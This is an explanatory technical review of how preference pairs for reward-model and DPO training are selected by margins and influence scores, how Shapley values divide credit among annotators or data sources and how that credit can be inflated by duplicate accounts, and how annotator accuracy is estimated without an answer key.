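At a margin of 0.4, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 40 people in 100 would choose the lower-scored response. At a margin of 4, only 2 would, so one person's choice is a far better guide to what most people prefer. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that a reward model's loss on the recorded data is closer to its expected loss, in mean squared error, when reward differences are larger and more consistent. In their experiments with three open models, filtering the data by reward difference gave more accurate reward models and better-aligned language models. The conclusion also held for DPO.

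Deng and colleagues argue that label noise makes a model underestimate differences between responses. Suppose 88% of people prefer response A to response B, a margin of 2. If accidental clicks reverse a random fifth of the labels, only 73% of the recorded choices favour A, and the best-fitting margin drops to about 1. Keeping only large-margin pairs counteracts this, because noise rarely reverses them, but it can overcorrect if every remaining label agrees. The scores can then grow without limit, as $\theta$ did in the rhyme example without the dissenter, so Deng and colleagues consider regularisation or early stopping essential.

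They tested the idea by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on sets of 2,000 pairs. The external margins came from an eight-billion-parameter reward model, and the implicit ones from a small Llama model already trained on 2,000 random pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
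|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Highest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative external margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

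Training on the clearest pairs worked better than training on pairs with near-zero margins in five of the six comparisons, and the near-zero pairs did worse than random ones every time. People labelled TL;DR and HH-RLHF, so the pattern isn't limited to AI labels. But the tests on those two datasets used 400 prompts each, so differences of a few points mean little. Neither margin was reliable everywhere. For example, the pairs with the highest implicit margins did much worse than random ones on TL;DR.

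Deng and colleagues therefore combine the margins. They convert each one into a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and then calculate

$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank near the top. The 2,000 highest-ranked pairs gave win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7% on the three datasets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with an AI judge, eight-billion-parameter models trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback had win rates about four percentage points higher than models trained on all of it.

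### Hard pairs

The argument for hard pairs is that they change the model more, because the slope of the loss is 0.5 at a margin of zero and only 0.02 at a margin of 4. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) therefore keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, as computed by a language model already trained on preferences.

Their argument treats zero as the smallest margin, but their ranking includes negative margins. It counts a pair with a margin of −3 as harder than one at zero, although the scoring model gives the rejected response a clearly higher score. If at least a tenth of the dataset has negative margins, the scoring model's ranking contradicts the label in every pair they select.

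Even so, the selected pairs did slightly better than random ones. Qi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO on four datasets, of which only SHP has labels from people. Training on the hard tenth of a dataset raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points over training on a random tenth. Each gain is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts, but there was a gain on all four datasets. The hard tenth also beat the whole dataset by up to 2.4 points on three datasets and was about equal to it on UltraFeedback.

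They also trained reward models and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. Training on the hard tenth gave accuracy 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than training on a random tenth, but training on the whole dataset did better in three of four cases. With the Skywork dataset, accuracy on reasoning problems was 83.5% after training on everything and 61.4% after training on the hard tenth. A random tenth gave 63.4%, so most of that loss came from discarding 90% of the data.

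Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached the opposite conclusion with nearly the same measure. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who flipped labels to study noise.) They randomly split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and computed its loss on each pair in the other half, then averaged the losses over three such splits. Since the DPO loss rises as the implicit margin falls, the pairs with the highest loss are roughly those that Qi and colleagues would call hardest.

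Four models with seven to nine billion parameters did better after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback than on all of it. The same was true of the easiest 60% of a smaller, cleaner dataset. When the researchers ordered the pairs from easiest to hardest, performance rose and then fell once training reached the hard pairs. They suggest that such pairs exceed the model's capacity. Across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to use rose from 64% for the three-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

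Label noise is the obvious alternative explanation. Gao and colleagues tested it by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This didn't help, so they concluded that noise was not the main cause. But the test is weak, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, flipping them all would leave 70% wrong. The drop in performance was also larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner dataset.

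Qi and colleagues included Gao and colleagues' method among their baselines. On UltraFeedback, it did worse than random selection in DPO training but better in reward-model training. This is weak evidence about which group is right, because Qi and colleagues kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues keep half. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out loss.

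### Plotting level and spread

A margin describes the gap between two responses but not whether either is any good. *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates quality from the gap with an Alignment Data Map. Each point on the map is a prompt and several models' responses to it. GPT-4o answers the same prompt, and an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, is used to measure how similar each response is to GPT-4o's answer. One axis shows the mean similarity and the other shows the spread. The map needs no preference labels, so developers could use it before paying annotators.

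Lee and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three equal parts: prompts with a high spread, prompts with a lower spread and a high mean, and prompts with a lower spread and a low mean. They trained two models on each part, using DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The table gives win rates averaged over both training methods and two benchmarks.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
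|---|---|---|
| High mean, low spread | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| Low mean, low spread | 32.8% | 36.9% |
| High spread | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Random third | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| Everything | 40.4% | 46.9% |

The best third contains good responses that differ little, which suggests that hard pairs teach more than clear ones, though nearly all of its advantage came from SimPO. With DPO on Llama 3 8B, it did about as well as a random third (45.2% against 45.0%) and worse than the full dataset (47.8%). Small differences weren't enough to make a pair useful, since the low-mean third had equally small differences and did about as well as random data. Similarity to one GPT-4o answer is also only a rough proxy for preference, because a good response may take a different approach.

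### The middle third

Zhang and colleagues began with influence scores instead of margins. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They used DPO to train two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, for five epochs (passes through the training pairs). After each epoch they scored every training pair by gradient similarity, split the pairs into thirds and continued training on each third separately.

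Training on the lowest third raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. Training on the middle third steadily lowered the loss and increased the margin. The highest third, which should help most, lowered the loss at first, but the loss later rose again while the average margin kept growing. This can happen when a model becomes very confident about a few pairs while doing worse on others. For example, if two pairs start with margins of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −1, the average margin rises from 1 to 2.5, but the average loss more than doubles to 0.66.

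Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Preferences are subjective, they argue, so a validation set only approximates what people want, and the pairs that match it most closely may teach its peculiarities. Their truncated influence function (TIF) discards both extremes:

$$\text{TIF}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta_{\text{small}} < \mathcal{I}(d) < \delta_{\text{large}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

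A pair with a value of 1 stays in the training set. The developer sets the two cut-offs as percentiles of the influence scores.

The scores are slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues propose two substitutes that need no gradients. The first, LossDiff, compares the current model with an auxiliary model trained on the validation set:

$$\text{LossDiff}(d) = \ell_d(\theta) - \ell_d(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

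If learning from the validation set lowers the loss on pair $d$ from 0.69 to 0.50, LossDiff is 0.19, which suggests that the pair and the validation set teach similar things. The connection with influence is easy to derive when the auxiliary model is one small gradient step away from the current one, so that $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{val}}$ for a small step size $\eta$. To a first approximation,

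$$\text{LossDiff}(d) \approx \eta\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top \nabla \ell_d$$

which is the gradient similarity multiplied by a constant. Real training takes many steps, so the match is looser. On Qwen3-0.6B the correlation between LossDiff and the influence score was 0.77.

The other substitute is the current model's implicit reward margin (IRM), which had a correlation of 0.67 with influence on the Llama model. A pair passes the combined filter, LossDiff-IRM, only if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges. Scoring the 5,000 pairs with the Llama model took about 5 minutes, excluding the time to train the auxiliary model, while computing the influence scores took 10 hours.

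The combined filter also agreed with TIF better than either substitute did alone. After one epoch, its selections and TIF's overlapped by 78% for Qwen and 77% for Llama, as a share of the smaller selection. Two random selections that each contain 60% of the data would overlap by about 60%, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Retraining Pythia-410M, a model small enough for exact scores, gives better support. The pairs chosen by LossDiff-IRM and by TIF led to win rates within about 1.2 points of each other on three benchmarks.

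In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of UltraFeedback for validation and trained each model for one epoch on the rest before scoring the pairs. They then trained on the selected pairs for two epochs. The table averages the DPO results over four benchmarks. A win means an AI judge preferred the model's response after preference training to its response before.

| Model | Share of training pairs kept | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Gain in points | Relative gain |
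|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77.8% | 86.6% | 8.8 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 6.9 | 11.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 11.0 | 16.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 64.2% | 75.9% | 11.7 | 18.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 12.2 | 17.7% |

The paper's headline figures are relative gains. The +11.42% it reports for Llama-3.1-8B is a gain of 8.8 percentage points in win rate. For Qwen3-8B it reports +15.14%, but the benchmark results work out at 11.2%. The gains are substantial either way, though tuning the cut-offs gives the method some advantage over training on all the data, which has no cut-offs to tune.

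The discarded pairs were of poor quality but still had some training value. After training only on those pairs, Llama-3.1-8B beat the version from before this training in 61–64% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Qwen3-8B improved less, and its win rate was below 50% on one of the benchmarks.

An AI model labelled UltraFeedback's pairs and an AI judge scored the results, so the experiments measure how well a filter helps one model learn another's preferences. AI labels may contain fewer accidental choices and differences in taste than human labels, which could change how many pairs belong in the discarded thirds.

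### How far the positions conflict

The disagreement is partly about what to measure.

| Source | Score | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Difference between reward scores | Large and consistent differences |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins combined | Highest, often the top 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss when the pair was held out | Lowest 50–60% |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin from a separate model | Lowest 10%, including negative margins |
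| Zhang and colleagues | LossDiff and implicit margin | Middle 52–64% |

A pair can be clear to a reward model and still hard for the language model in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for exactly these pairs by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the external one:

$$M_{\text{AP}} = |\text{external margin}| - |\text{implicit margin}|$$

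Using the sizes of the margins rather than their signed values guards against mistakes by the reward model. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's margin favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model's favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins would give $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$ and put the pair near the top of the list. Subtracting the sizes gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

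Huang and colleagues trained two models on the top 40% of pairs by this measure. Their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting for large external margins or small implicit ones also helped, but less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, selecting by the combined measure gave an average score across four benchmarks that was within a point of LossDiff-IRM's on Qwen3-8B and about six points lower on Llama-3.1-8B.

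The amount of label noise also affects whether hard pairs are worth keeping, especially those where the model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose a model's predictions about what annotators really prefer are well calibrated, and 10% of labels are wrong at random. If the model favours the rejected response by a margin of 4, either the model is wrong and the label is right, with probability $0.018 \times 0.9 = 0.016$, or the model is right and the label is wrong, with probability $0.982 \times 0.1 = 0.098$. About 86% of the labels on such pairs are therefore mistakes. With only 1% of labels wrong overall, the share falls to 36%. Pairs with a margin near zero are also hard, but their share of mistakes is about the same as in the whole dataset, because the model rates both responses as about equally likely to be preferred.

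DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training starts, because the model and its frozen copy are identical. The margin can therefore show which pairs are hard for the model only after some preference training. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using SimPO's version of the margin, which depends on the average log-probability of each response's tokens and needs no frozen copy. The length of training may explain why Deng and colleagues found the clearest pairs so useful while Zhang and colleagues drop those with the highest influence. High-influence pairs helped at first in Zhang and colleagues' experiment too, and Deng and colleagues trained only briefly, on 2,000 pairs for two epochs.

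Two results on the UltraFeedback dataset still conflict. Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs. Qi and colleagues also selected pairs with the most negative margins, but did slightly better than random. The difference may lie in the scoring models. Deng and colleagues' model was trained on a sample of the dataset, so a strongly negative margin probably marks a label that contradicts those of similar pairs. Qi and colleagues used a model that another team had trained, and its disagreements with the labels may reflect different style preferences. Until someone tests this, the safer choice is to recheck or drop pairs with strongly negative margins, which Gao and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues' results for the lowest third both support.

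### Does a good pair for one model help another?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair can help one model and harm another, based partly on how much the pairs selected for different models overlap. Models from the same family, such as the three Pythia models, shared more of their selected pairs than models from different families did. This shows that which pairs the filter selects depends on the model, but not that a pair selected for only one model would harm the other.

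Keeping only the pairs that GPT-4's scores favoured also had opposite effects on two models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, however, so chance could account for much of the difference.

Other results suggest that much of a pair's value carries over from one model to another. Gao and colleagues tracked when models of two to nine billion parameters learnt to tell the chosen response from the rejected one in each of 300 test pairs. The models learnt the pairs in a similar order across 40 training runs that used different models and samples of the data. Qi and colleagues scored the Skywork data with three different pairs of models, and the reward models trained on the resulting selections had accuracies of 74.9% to 75.9%. They infer that a pair that is hard for one model is generally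 hard for all of them, but the accuracies could also be similar because different selections were equally useful.

Deng and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether pairs selected with one model are useful for training others. They selected 6,000 pairs using implicit margins from a small Llama model together with an external reward model, then trained models from other families on them. Training on these pairs instead of the full dataset raised the length-adjusted win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% for Mistral 7B and from 39.7% to 46.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but barely changed it for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 50.0% to 50.2%.

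Models may largely agree on which pairs are harder but differ in how many of the hard ones they can learn from, as Gao and colleagues found with three sizes of Qwen. A developer could then reuse another model's ranking but would have to choose the cut-off again. To test whether each model needs its own ranking, researchers could select pairs for two models, train each model on both selections and see whether each performs better when trained on the pairs selected for it.

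## How can credit be shared among annotators or data sources?

Margins and influence scores rank individual preference pairs, but developers buy judgements in batches and may want to know how much each annotator or vendor contributed to a model's improvement. Leave-one-out value can also be computed for batches, but it gives too little credit to two contributors who supply similar judgements, because removing either one leaves the other's in place.

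Suppose a developer trains a reward model on judgements from annotators A, B and C, and B's judgements are an exact copy of A's. Accuracy on held-out judgements depends on whose data the developer uses:

| Judgements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A, B or both | 60% |
| C | 58% |
| C with A, B or both | 66% |

Removing either A or B alone makes no difference, because B's data is a copy of A's. Removing C lowers accuracy from 66% to 60%. The leave-one-out values are therefore 0, 0 and 6, although the three annotators together raised accuracy by 16 points. A developer who dropped both A and B because their values were zero would lose 8 points.

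### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit among annotators by considering every order in which their data could be added. In each order, an annotator's credit is the change in the model's accuracy when their data is added. Their Shapley value is the average of these credits over all orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
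|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Average** | **4.67** | **4.67** | **6.67** |

For $n$ contributors, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all contributors, $S$ is a group that doesn't include contributor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the utility after training on that group's data. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. If $i$ is A and $S$ contains only C, the fraction is 1/6, because this happens only in the order C, A, B.

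The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of Shapley's conditions. A contributor who doesn't change the utility of any group gets zero. Two contributors who would make the same difference to every group get the same value. If the utility is the sum of two measures, each contributor's value is the sum of their values on the two measures. The values add up to the total gain, which is 16 points here.

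Leave-one-out value meets the first three conditions but fails the one about the total, since 0, 0 and 6 don't add up to 16. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), who introduced Data Shapley in *What is your data worth?*, list only the first three conditions and incorrectly say that leave-one-out value violates them.

An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible group of contributors, which takes $2^n - 1$ runs for $n$ contributors. That is 7 runs for three annotators, 511 for nine and more than a billion for thirty. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders. They add contributors one at a time, retrain after each addition, and stop once the utility is close to that of the full dataset, assuming the remaining contributors would add almost nothing. A hundred random orders of thirty annotators take at most 3,000 runs. But the estimates are noisy for redundant contributors. A's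 credit is 10, 8 or 0 depending on the order, so an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about half a point, a tenth of the true value. Their faster version makes a single pass through the data in each random order and records how the utility changes after each gradient step.

Ghorbani and Zou tested the values on emails and images with deliberately wrong labels. Checking the lowest-valued items first found the errors sooner than checking in order of leave-one-out value. On two of the three models, using leave-one-out values was about as good as checking at random. The models were trained on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

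Other methods choose the groups differently. Group testing trains on random groups and estimates the difference in value between two contributors by comparing the groups that contain one with those that contain the other. Stratified sampling draws groups of each size separately. DU-Shapley replaces a group of sources with a random sample of about as many data points. All of these methods still need a training run for each group they sample. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about sampling methods in general. With a language model, even a few hundred runs may cost too much.

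### Nine training runs instead of 511

Tamine and colleagues train one model per source and calculate how a model trained on any combination of sources would score a given response. Their method uses a property of DPO and related losses. Suppose a developer trains on the sources one after another and uses the model from each stage as the frozen copy for the next. The loss for source $i$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[g\big(\beta\,[f(x, y_w) - f(x, y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } f(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

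The function $g$ gives the loss its shape and is $-\log\sigma$ for DPO. Only $f$, the change in log-probability during the current stage, enters the loss. The best $f$ for a source is therefore the same whichever model the stage starts from. If training reaches the exact optimum each time, every source shifts the gap between two responses' log-probabilities by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up in any order. The score that a group $S$ of sources would give a response is

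$$s_S(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi_i$ the model trained on source $i$ alone. The score differs from the true log-probability by a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared.

For example, suppose the base model gives two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −41, a gap of 1. Training on one source changes them to −39 and −42, which raises the gap by 2. Training on another source instead changes them to −41 and −40.5, which lowers the gap by 1.5. Training on both should give a gap of $1 + 2 - 1.5 = 1.5$. With nine sources, nine training runs are enough to score responses for all 511 combinations of sources.

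The proof needs strong assumptions. Each source's loss must have a finite minimum, which DPO lacks when every label agrees, as in the rhyme example without the dissenter. The main experiments use IPO, a variant that avoids this problem by pulling the margin towards a fixed target. Taken literally, the proof also requires every source to determine the best scores for every prompt, but a source with only maths questions cannot determine them for poems. Real training also stops before the exact optimum. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the shifts add up in practice.

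Tamine and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where its prompts came from, including ShareGPT, UltraChat and four parts of the FLAN collection. For groups of three, six and nine sources, they trained each of four small language models (SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5) on the sources in three different orders. They then compared the calculated log-probability gaps with the trained models' gaps on 512 held-out pairs. As a baseline, they repeated the same training three times with different random seeds. In every case, the average error of the calculated gaps was at most twice the average difference between these repeated runs. Changing the order of the sources also changed the results by at most twice that difference. Tests with DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results.

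This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate the Shapley values are. Errors in the gaps might cancel out or change the ranking of two similar sources. Training a model on each of the seven combinations of three sources would have allowed a direct comparison with the exact values.

Developers usually pool their data and train on it all together, whereas the method describes training on one source after another. With SmolLM, the two procedures differed by 1.20 to 1.43 times the variation between repeated runs, and they ranked the responses differently in only 1.3% to 3.0% of held-out pairs. The difference could be larger for redundant sources. If the pool contains only source A's data, adding an exact copy leaves the best model unchanged because the average loss is the same. Training on A and then on the copy shifts every gap twice, so the method wouldn't treat the copy as redundant.

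To calculate the values, Tamine and colleagues generated 16 short responses to each of the 512 prompts with the base model. For each combination of sources, they picked the response with the highest calculated score and had three reward models rate it. The combination's utility was its average rating, on a scale that made the three models' ratings comparable.

The values for Qwen2.5 were broadly consistent across the three reward models. Sources with a large positive value under one model tended to have positive values under the others, and several contributed little under any of them. The values for ShareGPT and UltraChat shifted most clearly, separating from those of the other sources when UltraRM gave the ratings. Most of the FLAN sources stayed close to zero. UltraRM comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, so its ratings of that dataset are not independent. A buyer who used a different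 reward model could reasonably assign different credit to ShareGPT.

The method assigns value to whole sources rather than to single judgements. In principle, each annotator could be a source if they had made enough judgements to train a useful model. Treating each of 15,000 judgements as a source would take 15,000 training runs, each on one pair. Even thirty sources have over a billion combinations to score, so a developer would have to combine the method with random sampling.

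### What happens when there are many sources

In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) study one source whose data stay fixed while other sources join the pool. They assume that the other sources are independent draws from a common population, and that utility depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data.

Suppose source $i$ has $n_i$ data points and joins $k$ other sources with $\bar n$ points each on average. If $k$ is large, the new data make up about $n_i/(k\bar n)$ of the pool, so the utility changes by about $c_i n_i/(k\bar n)$. The number $c_i$ measures how much utility improves as the pool becomes more like source $i$ and less like the typical mixture. The Shapley value gives every group size equal weight, so with $I$ sources in total,

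$$\phi_i \approx \frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

For a source of average size, this comes to $0.28c_i$ with 10 sources, $0.052c_i$ with 100 and $0.0075c_i$ with 1,000. The sum in brackets grows like $\log I$, so the value shrinks like $(\log I)/I$.

The approximation averages zero across the population because $c_i$ measures how a source departs from the typical mixture. It therefore gives some sources negative values, just as influence scores always do for some judgements. A source that resembles the typical mixture gets a value close to zero, even though the pool as a whole may be very useful. The approximation omits terms of order $1/I$, including the average source's share of the total gain. These are smaller than the main term only by a factor of about $\log I$, or 7 for 1,000 sources, so the approximation is rough even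 in large pools.

An estimation error of 0.01 might be acceptable with ten sources but could exceed a source's entire value with a thousand. For random-order sampling, the proof requires the number of orders to grow faster than $I^2/(\log I)^2$ in the worst case. In a simulation with up to 3,500 sources, the error of random-order sampling fell faster than the worst case implied, and DU-Shapley and stratified sampling also moved closer to the formula as the pool grew. But the simulation used artificial data and an artificial utility function, and it trained no model, so it remains unclear how well the formula describes preference training.

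### Could Shapley values set pay?

The values add up to the total gain, so they seem well suited to dividing a budget. If the developer in the first example pays $3,000 per point of accuracy, the 16 points are worth $48,000. A and B each get $14,000, and C gets $20,000.

In a large workforce, each annotator's share of the credit becomes too small to measure. If 16 points are divided among 1,000 annotators, the average share is 0.016 points. A single judgement in a 1,000-judgement test set is worth 0.1 points, more than six times as much. Valuing vendors or large groups of annotators is more realistic.

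A negative value is also hard to turn into a payment, especially if the contributor did nothing wrong. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting disease, and found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They suspect this was because Nottingham's patients differed from those elsewhere. Older people were more likely to be diagnosed in the population as a whole, but not noticeably more likely in Nottingham. An annotator whose tastes differ from those in the validation set could likewise get a negative value for careful work.

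The payment would also depend on who else took part, which an annotator can't know when accepting the job. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls dependence on one fixed dataset a fundamental limitation of Data Shapley. Distributional Shapley instead averages a data point's value over datasets drawn from the same population. This makes the payment less dependent on who else happened to sign up, but the buyer has to know what the population looks like.

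Ghorbani and Zou explicitly do not propose paying people exactly the value this measure assigns to their data. They note that it ignores privacy and people's personal connection to their data. It also ignores the time an annotator spends, so if pay followed it, a careful annotator whose judgements duplicate someone else's would earn less for the same effort.

### How contributors could inflate their values

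Paying by Shapley value gives contributors a reason to copy their own data. In the first example, A would have a value of 9 and C a value of 7 if B were absent. If A secretly owns B's account, the pair gets 9.33 and C gets 6.67, so A earns an extra $1,000 at C's expense even though the model is no better. This happens because C is credited with 2 more points when it joins first, and the copy reduces the share of orders in which it does so from a half to a third. With $k$ identical accounts, A's total is $10 - 2/(k+1)$, so A can never gain more than 1 point.

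If a stranger copied A's data, A's pay would fall from $27,000 to $14,000. The stranger would be paid as much as A, because the rule gives identical contributors equal values.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that copying one's data into a second account never lowers the two accounts' combined Shapley value, provided that contributions have diminishing returns and the copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. One party supplied 0s and 8s, and a second party supplied 2s and 8s and then added up to four copies of its dataset. The second party's combined value rose with each copy, while the first party's value fell.

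The Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight, removes the incentive to copy. In the annotator example, A's total stays at 9 with one copy and falls to 6.75 with two. One copy still lowers C's value from 7 to 6.5, and the values then add up to 15.5 instead of 16. Under leave-one-out value, even one copy reduces A's total to zero, but two honest annotators who happen to supply equivalent data also receive zero.

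Contributors can also gain by splitting their data between accounts, without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example in which two suppliers' datasets are useful only together, so each supplier gets half the value. If one supplier divides its data between two accounts and all three parts are necessary, each account gets a third, and that supplier gets two thirds in total. With nine accounts, it would get nine tenths. They use this example to prove that no payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and stop suppliers from gaining by opening more accounts. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call such splitting a shell company attack and propose a group value that resists it. Burnat and Davidson note that this defence assumes the data stay the same, so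 it doesn't cover paraphrased or synthetic additions.

Under the large-pool formula, a supplier with a positive $c_i$ can roughly double their value by submitting every record twice, which doubles $n_i$ without changing $c_i$. Splitting the same records between two accounts would change little, because each account would get about half the value. Extra copies affect utility here because this model, unlike the annotator example, assumes that utility depends on the proportions of data in the pool.

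To keep contributors from gaining by submitting copies, Burnat and Davidson group identical or very similar records before calculating Shapley values, and limit each group's weight however many copies it contains. In tests on synthetic classification data, contributors who submitted copies or near-copies under several names were paid 1.74 times what they would have received for honest submissions with ordinary Shapley values, but only 0.96 times with the grouped version. The copies can still distort the final model if the developer trains it on the raw submissions.

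Grouping is harder to apply to preference judgements. Developers often ask several annotators to judge the same pair, and two honest people who agree produce the same records as one person with two accounts. Merging matching records would therefore discard honest second opinions that the developer paid for. Comparing records also can't detect a supplier who gives each account different pairs to judge, so the developer needs other evidence, such as identity checks or links between the accounts.

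## How can a reliable annotator be recognised without an answer key?

Influence scores and Shapley values measure annotators' work against a validation set, so a developer needs some trusted judgements to use either method. Without these, the developer can still check whether annotators agree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

If the developer knew how often each annotator was right, combining their answers would be easy. An annotator who is right with probability $p$ gets the weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log odds of being right. This is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. Suppose one 90% annotator chooses response A and five 60% annotators choose response B. The weights total 2.20 for A and 2.03 for B. If both responses were equally likely to be better before the votes and the annotators make mistakes independently,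 A is better with probability 54%, although B wins the majority vote five to one. If a sixth 60% annotator also chose B, B would be better with probability 56%.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In practice, nobody knows these accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them for patient records, where the patient's true response is unavailable. Applied to comparisons, their method works like this:

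1. Guess the right answer to each comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of comparisons on which they match the guess.
3. Convert the accuracies into weights and calculate the probability that each answer is right.
4. Recalculate the accuracies from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

Suppose annotators A, B and C judge the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 44. On the rest, the other two outvote A 12 times, B 14 times and C 30 times. Annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce these counts on average, and the algorithm eventually recovers those accuracies.

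| Estimated accuracy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| After one round of reweighting | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| Final | 90% | 80% | 60% |

At first, A has an estimated 34% chance of being right on the 12 comparisons where B and C disagree with A. By the end, A's weight is 2.20 and B's and C's total 1.79, which raises the chance to 60%, so the algorithm overturns the majority on all 12. It can do this only because it works with probabilities. After the first round, the majority's answer is still more likely on every comparison, so a version that kept only the more likely answers would never move away from the majority. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

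The full model, like the version in the crowdsourcing company Toloka's software, estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. It can therefore represent a doctor who often misses a condition but rarely diagnoses it in patients who don't have it, or an annotator who favours the response on the left.

The method assumes that every comparison has one right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If C copied B, they would outvote A whenever A disagreed. The algorithm would then rate B and C as perfect and A, the best of the three, as 74% accurate. Two annotators who both favour long responses cause a similar problem without copying. Where tastes differ, an annotator with a minority view looks inaccurate.

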